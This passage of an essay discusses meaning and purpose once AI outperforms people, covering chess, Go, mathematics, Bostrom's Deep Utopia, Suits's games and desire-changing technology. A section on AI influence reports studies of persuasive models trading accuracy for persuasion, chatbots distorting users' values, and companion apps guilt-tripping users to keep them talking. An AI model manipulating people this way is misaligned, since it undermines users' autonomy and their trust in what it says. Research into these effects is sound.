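People in all three fields have several motives, and AI affects each motive differently. The table's judgements about Go are the least certain because they rest mainly on what a few leading players have said and done.

| Motive | Chess | Go | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what nobody has done | Players can still be the best human, but not the best of all | The same, and for Lee this was not enough | Most at risk, because AI may get there first |
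| Understanding | Survives, and computers help | Survives, though players can copy a move without knowing why it works | Survives if people can follow what AI finds |
| Play | Thriving | Survives, but not for everyone who saw Go as an art | Survives for people who enjoy a problem even when the answer exists |
| Reputation | Survives, because players compete without help | Survives for the same reason | Weaker, because a paper no longer shows what its author can do |
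| Income | Good for a few stars | Survives for professionals as long as sponsors and fans want human players | Depends on teaching and on whoever funds research |
| Usefulness | Never mattered much | Never mattered much | Shrinks in research and lasts longer in teaching |

A secure income for everyone would remove Avigad's worry about who will pay mathematicians, but it would not help Hampshire. It might help people who do mathematics for play or understanding, since they would no longer have to publish or win grants. People who want to discover something new or to be useful would still suffer.

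### Why games may be a poor guide

Several mathematicians take comfort from chess. Barak notes that it is thriving, and Baker expects people to go on doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess. But chess stays interesting when players ban computers during a game, because spectators want to see what two people can do, whereas an engineer who needs a theorem doesn't care who proved it. Barak therefore rejects a proposal that university departments reserve jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, arguing that anyone who cares about what mathematics is for can't ignore discoveries made with AI.

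Chess players can also keep playing each other however many games computers win, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Baker replies that there will always be harder problems, and has notebooks full of questions that today's public models can't answer. Such problems help mathematicians only as long as people can solve some of them before an AI does.

Parts of mathematics could become more like chess. Huge numbers of teenagers still train for the International Mathematical Olympiad, although Kontorovich says he can get perfect scores on its problems by pressing a button. Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy won jobs in equation-solving duels, according to Barak. They kept their best methods secret to help them win the next duel, so a return to contests might make mathematics less open.

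Most skilled jobs are more like mathematics than chess. Patients want to get well, and people crossing a bridge want it to stay up. A surgeon or engineer who lost the satisfaction of being needed could not recover it by competing in front of a crowd.

### How long the grief might last

All these mathematicians wrote or spoke before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and several were reacting to news only days or weeks old. Opinions have already become outdated quickly. Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the mathematician Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The grief could fade as quickly as that confidence did, although Lee was still describing his loss ten years after AlphaGo.

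Lee and today's mathematicians learned their skills when people were still the best at them. Younger people may not feel the same loss. The two players in Geneva, Gukesh and Javohir Sindorov of Uzbekistan, are both 20. They were born years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and they became grandmasters even though they could never have hoped to play better than every machine.

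## Purpose when effort is not needed and desires can be changed

Gukesh and Sindorov had to spend years learning to play chess as well as they do. At technological maturity, a machine might put the same skill into anybody's brain overnight. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about how people would live in such a world. He assumes that AI does what people ask and that people have already dealt with poverty, disease and war.

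### How redundancy spreads beyond paid work

People who lose only their paid work can still keep fit, study, shop and bring up children. Under deep redundancy, people have no practical reason to do any of these things themselves.

People might no longer need to exercise to stay fit, because tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. They would also have less practical reason to shop for clothes, because an AI that knew their taste better than they did would choose clothes they liked more. Ginevra Davis notes in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component and lose their appeal without it.

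Learning would be much harder to replace. A machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between a person's brain cells, work out what they encode, and add the new knowledge without damaging the old or changing the person's character. Bostrom says this looks like a task for mature superintelligence, and that until then people will still have to read, think and talk (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*). People who expected to live for thousands of years might put off learning some answers, much as they might save a rare bottle of champagne.

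Raising children is the most troubling case. Bostrom writes that if AI were better at teaching, comforting and changing nappies, parents might be "slightly harming" a child whenever they did "some DIY parenting" (Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*). But he told Bi that a relationship with one particular person can be valuable in itself, even if a robot could replace that person without anyone noticing. This justifies parents doing the work themselves only if the relationship is worth more to the child than the AI's better care.

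### What technology could supply

An activity can be good for people in several ways, and technology would affect each of them differently.

| Good | What technology could do | What would be left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Produce it directly, with drugs or changes to the brain | Nothing |
| Absorbing experience, such as following a proof or looking at a painting | Supply endless material and a mind better able to appreciate it | Paying attention |
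| Activity | Design suitable challenges | Taking part |
| Purpose, meaning a worthwhile goal that takes effort to reach | Remove most of it by reaching the goal with less trouble | Finding goals that a machine can't reach for them |
| Meaning | Produce the feeling that life has it | Loving what is good, though some philosophers think people must also bring it about |

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom warns against dismissing pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but possibly the single most important thing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander imagines a walk in the woods that combines the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity. Some pleasures also wear out more slowly than others. A reader might get everything out of Shakespeare within a few decades, but a cup of tea on someone's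 200th birthday could be as good as one on their 100th.

Purpose and meaning are at greater risk. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts were redundant could not do that. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than people have now.

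Matthew Hammerton, a philosopher who reviewed the book, thinks this shows only that one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, because Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Hammerton also asks how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Suppose someone had a thousand times as much pleasure as people have today but no purpose. To say whether that life was better than an ordinary one, we would need a way to weigh pleasure against purpose, and the book doesn't provide one.

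### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to give people any experience they want. Someone lying in a tank could feel as if they were climbing Everest or curing cancer. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences.

Thomas Hurka explains the refusal in his half of *Games and the Good*; Tasioulas wrote the other half. People in the machine have false beliefs about their surroundings and never reach any of their goals, so they lack both knowledge and achievement.

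People may also refuse to enter the machine because they are attached to a familiar life. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, told students to imagine they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. About half chose to stay. The samples were small, but the results suggest that people care less about reality than their refusal implies.

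People in a deep utopia could climb real mountains, so it doesn't have to be an experience machine. Hurka offers a rough way to measure their achievements. Each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every smaller goal that served as a means to it. Suppose a climber reaches a summit by setting up two camps, each of which takes two supply trips. The trips are worth one unit each, the camps three each and the summit seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected errands would be worth only seven. If a machine lifted the climber to the top, the total would be one at most.

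The numbers only illustrate how an achievement could keep its value when nobody needs the result. Hurka thinks the value lies in doing something difficult and complicated, and games are the clearest case.

### A world of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already argued that people in utopia would play games. The hero of his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer while the ants work. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", as quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026).

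A game in this sense has a goal that makes sense without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. It also has rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching the goal, and players who accept the rules because they want to play. A farmer who harvests by hand but would gladly use a machine if it cost less is not playing a game.

In Suits's utopia, machines read people's minds and give them whatever they wish for. Anyone there who builds a house by hand or does scientific research is overcoming an unnecessary obstacle. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher calls such activities "games by default", unlike chess or golf, which are games by design. Suits thought playing games was the best thing anyone could do, while Hurka thinks it is only one good among many.

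Suits's definitions are not quite consistent. Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, point out that he defined inefficiency as using more of a limited resource than necessary. In utopia nothing is limited, so no way of getting a ball into a hole is inefficient, and by his own definition golf would not be a game. Erspamer and Ridge suggest a repair based on Hurka's work, which replaces inefficiency with difficulty. Golf would then still count as a game, because a hole-in-one is hard to make however many balls and hours the golfer has.

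Christopher Yorke objects instead that nobody can say what the games would be like. Suits said that utopia would contain no harm or boredom. Yorke thinks this rules out boxing, games that require lying, games of pure luck and games with a known winning strategy. He would even exclude chess, because people would have unlimited time to study it. Danaher replies in Philosophical Disquisitions that good enough medicine could heal the boxers and that people could switch to a new game whenever they solved an old one. A machine's solution might also be too complicated for humans to use, as some computer solutions to chess endgames already are.

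### Danaher's case for withdrawing into games

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that a life of games would be an improvement for most people. Employers have arbitrary power over their workers, jobs are often insecure, and people spend much of their free time making themselves more employable. Taking a job may be sensible for each person even though the resulting system is bad for the majority.

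Danaher sees a problem with welcoming automation as an escape from bad jobs. Machines that could do those jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and helping the poor, which many people find meaningful. He once proposed that people use technology to enhance themselves so they could keep up, but he now thinks this might not work in time and could pull them back into the competition they had escaped. Instead, he recommends leaving the important work to machines and spending life on friends, family and games.

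Danaher's main argument is that people can practise a craft better when they don't have to sell what they make. A carpenter who sells tables has to consider what customers will pay, and may have to work faster and less carefully than good work requires. Someone who makes tables for love can take the time to make each one properly. Danaher also defends idleness, on the grounds that a person with no employer or customers to please is freer to decide what to do, so an idle life may be more autonomous than a busy one.

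He accepts that the games would be trivial, in the sense that winning them would serve no higher purpose, but the players' skills, friendships and disappointments would be real. People who wanted to keep doing important work might also have a duty to stop. If driverless cars are safer, a person who insists on driving endangers others to feel useful, and a surgeon who insists on operating could be doing the same.

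Safety is a good reason for the surgeon to step aside, but it doesn't make golf a satisfying replacement for surgery. Danaher's evidence that people would not become idle came mostly from older basic-income experiments. In the larger American trial described earlier, people mostly used their extra time for leisure, though this isn't a problem for anyone who accepts his defence of idleness.

### Obstacles that anyone can remove

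A sailor caught in a storm today has to keep pumping out water or drown. In utopia, the sailor could summon a machine to get home safely, so pumping would be a kind of pretence. An obstacle that people can remove whenever they like seems to give them no real reason to act.

Mountaineers already face something similar, because they could take a helicopter up many of the mountains they climb. Astral Codex Ten notes that this doesn't spoil climbing, since everybody regards the helicopter as cheating. Climbers want to climb the mountain, and a helicopter can't give them that. The objection that unneeded effort is pointless is stronger for people who don't care about climbing and only want to do something that matters. They could give themselves a task, but they would know that nothing depended on it.

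Alexander's favourite idea in the book is a brief suggestion for dealing with this. People could set up zones where the helpful machines don't work, so that anyone who fell into a crevasse might really die. Alexander asks whether the law should allow zones where a fallen climber who begged for rescue would get no help, even after using a safe word agreed in advance. People could also make less deadly arrangements, such as agreeing to live for a year in whatever house they managed to build, however badly the roof leaked. These arrangements would give people a real reason to work, although they would still have entered them because they wanted something to do.

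Suits had doubts of his own. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, people in utopia decide that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better, then ban those built by computers. Mitchell writes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that carpentry then becomes necessary again. Research Outreach describes their choice as "oblivion or delusion". *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015) rejects this pessimism and argues that the best life is one played as a game.

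Better knowledge could spoil some games even for those who love them. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines that scientists know the perfect training programme and can predict from a person's genes exactly how much they will be able to lift. The few people with the best genes would then compete only on how faithfully they followed the programme, and one of them might lose because they missed a session to attend their mother's funeral. If people could redesign their bodies, it would be hard to say what counted as an unfair advantage. Team sports would be less predictable than weightlifting, and players could choose rules that left more to chance.

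### Tasks that only one person can do

Other people can provide less artificial reasons to act. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to write the speech for his wedding. A machine could write a better one, but that would not give Ben what he wants, so Anna has a reason to write it herself. Similarly, a child's drawing matters to the parents because their child drew it. Clearer Thinking discusses a case like Anna's, and Bostrom thinks such reasons are common.

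Traditions also depend on people taking part themselves. A village that sent robots to perform its yearly ceremony would not really have continued it. People could also honour a promise or carry out a dead grandmother's wishes. Bostrom compares these quieter reasons for acting to stars, which are hidden during the day by the brightness of the sun. Once people no longer had to deal with hunger and injustice, they might take much more care over how they treated their friends or remembered their ancestors.

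In one less convincing version, which Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and perhaps alters their own brain to keep the pledge. The second person then has to climb to save the first from misery. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of playing for a team that a whole community cares about. He thinks religion may be a stronger case, because nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. But if a superintelligence worked out which religion was true and what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like a routine obligation, such as paying taxes.

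The wedding speech gives Anna a purpose because Ben wants it whether or not she needs something to do. But if Ben could change his own desires and Anna hated writing speeches, he might stop wanting one out of consideration for her.

### Whether the people would still be like us

Davis doubts that humans with their present bodies and desires would live in Bostrom's world. People could change what they wanted with a thought or a pill, and according to Arena Magazine, they would choose to. Most inhabitants would then be new kinds of beings, whose problems might have little to do with boredom or the lack of a career.

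Robin Hanson makes a related criticism in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias. He doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control of such a world for long. Even if they did, he expects their culture to change enormously. Bostrom says little about honour or having countless descendants, for example, although many people in the past cared about both.

Bostrom could answer that his question still matters to people alive today, some of whom might live to see technological maturity. They would have to decide how much to change themselves, starting from the values they have now. But those values may have shifted by then, because AI can influence people long before anyone can edit a brain.

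### How AI already influences people

Talking to an AI can change people's political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. Models usually persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study tested political opinions, which are easier to measure than what people want from life, so it is only indirect evidence about desires.

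Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how it influenced people's values and decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it had grown over time. Some people seemed to send partners or relatives messages exactly as Claude had written them. Users gave the riskier conversations better ratings, so a company that trained its AI to please users could make the problem worse without intending to.

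AI companions can influence people more than a single conversation can, because people return to them every day. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, found that 72% had tried one and about half used one regularly. Nearly a third said the conversations were at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot but did not control how much they used them, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

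Companies have a reason to keep people talking to their AI companions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps. In about two out of five, the app tried to stop the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation much longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger. People's behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to what they enjoy.

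Most people's first reaction is that spending more time with AI and less with humans would be bad. In Clearer Thinking, Bostrom wonders whether this reaction partly reflects how older people grew up. A generation raised with AI friends might consider it a prejudice. But their approval would not prove the change was good, because the AI would have helped form the tastes they used to judge it.

### Choosing what to want

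People already take drugs to change what they want. Hendershot and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 people either a placebo or low doses of semaglutide, a drug best known for reducing appetite. After nine weeks, those on the drug craved alcohol less and drank less on the days they drank, though they did not clearly drink on fewer days. The trial was small, but it shows how a medicine might weaken a desire without relying on willpower.

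Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains why this kind of change seems unobjectionable. Someone can want a drink and also want not to want it. A drug that removes the craving helps them become more like the person they want to be.

Choosing new desires is harder when someone has no settled wish to guide them. Suppose a bored former lawyer can take a pill that creates a passion for gardening, or another that creates an equally strong passion for counting pebbles. Either pill would leave the lawyer delighted with the choice, so later satisfaction can't show which one to take.

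The lawyer could judge by present values instead. Someone who cares about injustice would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to it, even if they would be calmer afterwards. But people's present values depend partly on where and when they grew up, and a person who always judged by them might never improve.

Trying out a change for a month would help, as long as the new desires didn't include a desire never to go back. Changing desires in small steps is less safe than it sounds, because someone might approve of every step and still end up with desires they would have rejected at the start. For example, someone who agreed each year to care 5% less about politics would care about 60% as much after ten years and 8% as much after fifty.

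Changing desires could solve a problem that economic growth can't. If 990 of the thousand families in the earlier example stopped wanting a beach house, the other ten could buy one for very little and nobody would feel deprived. But each family would have a reason to wait for the others to change, since those who still wanted a house would get one cheaply.

The same technology would be dangerous if a government or company controlled it. Rulers who no longer needed their people might find it easier to make them content without a vote than to let them vote. Even a voluntary pill could make people content in this way if it was free and dissatisfaction was unpleasant. People would need to settle who could offer such changes, and on what terms, while they could still object.

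### Minds that like to work

The mix of desires in a population can also change without anyone altering their own, if minds with some desires multiply faster than others. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of "ems", software copies of human brains. Running another copy costs little, so competition pushes wages down to about the cost of the hardware. Employers prefer the most productive workers, so most ems end up as copies of fewer than a thousand people. They work most of their waking hours, and some are made for a single task, then end or retire a few hours later.

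Hanson assumed that brain scanning would succeed before other kinds of AI could do most jobs, which now looks unlikely. But the argument about selection applies to any mind that employers can copy. Suppose 1% of the minds for hire enjoy their work and produce 10% more as a result. If employers make copies in proportion to what each kind produces, the minds that enjoy their work will be half the workforce after about 48 rounds of copying and 99% after about 96, or about eight years at one round a month.

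Developers wouldn't have to wait for selection. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant AI could therefore love sorting invoices, if its developers knew how to give it that desire. Such minds would not have the problem of purpose that *Deep Utopia* describes, because the economy would need the work they enjoyed. If they were conscious, it would be hard to say whether their employers were treating them well, because someone might have designed or selected them to sincerely approve of conditions that any human would refuse.

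Selection would also affect people who could alter themselves. As an earlier section explained, patient savers would tend to end up owning most of the wealth, and some people might make themselves more patient to join them. Others might remove their ambition and be happy gardening. If property rights held, the gardeners could live well for centuries, but they would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth and have less and less say in what happened.
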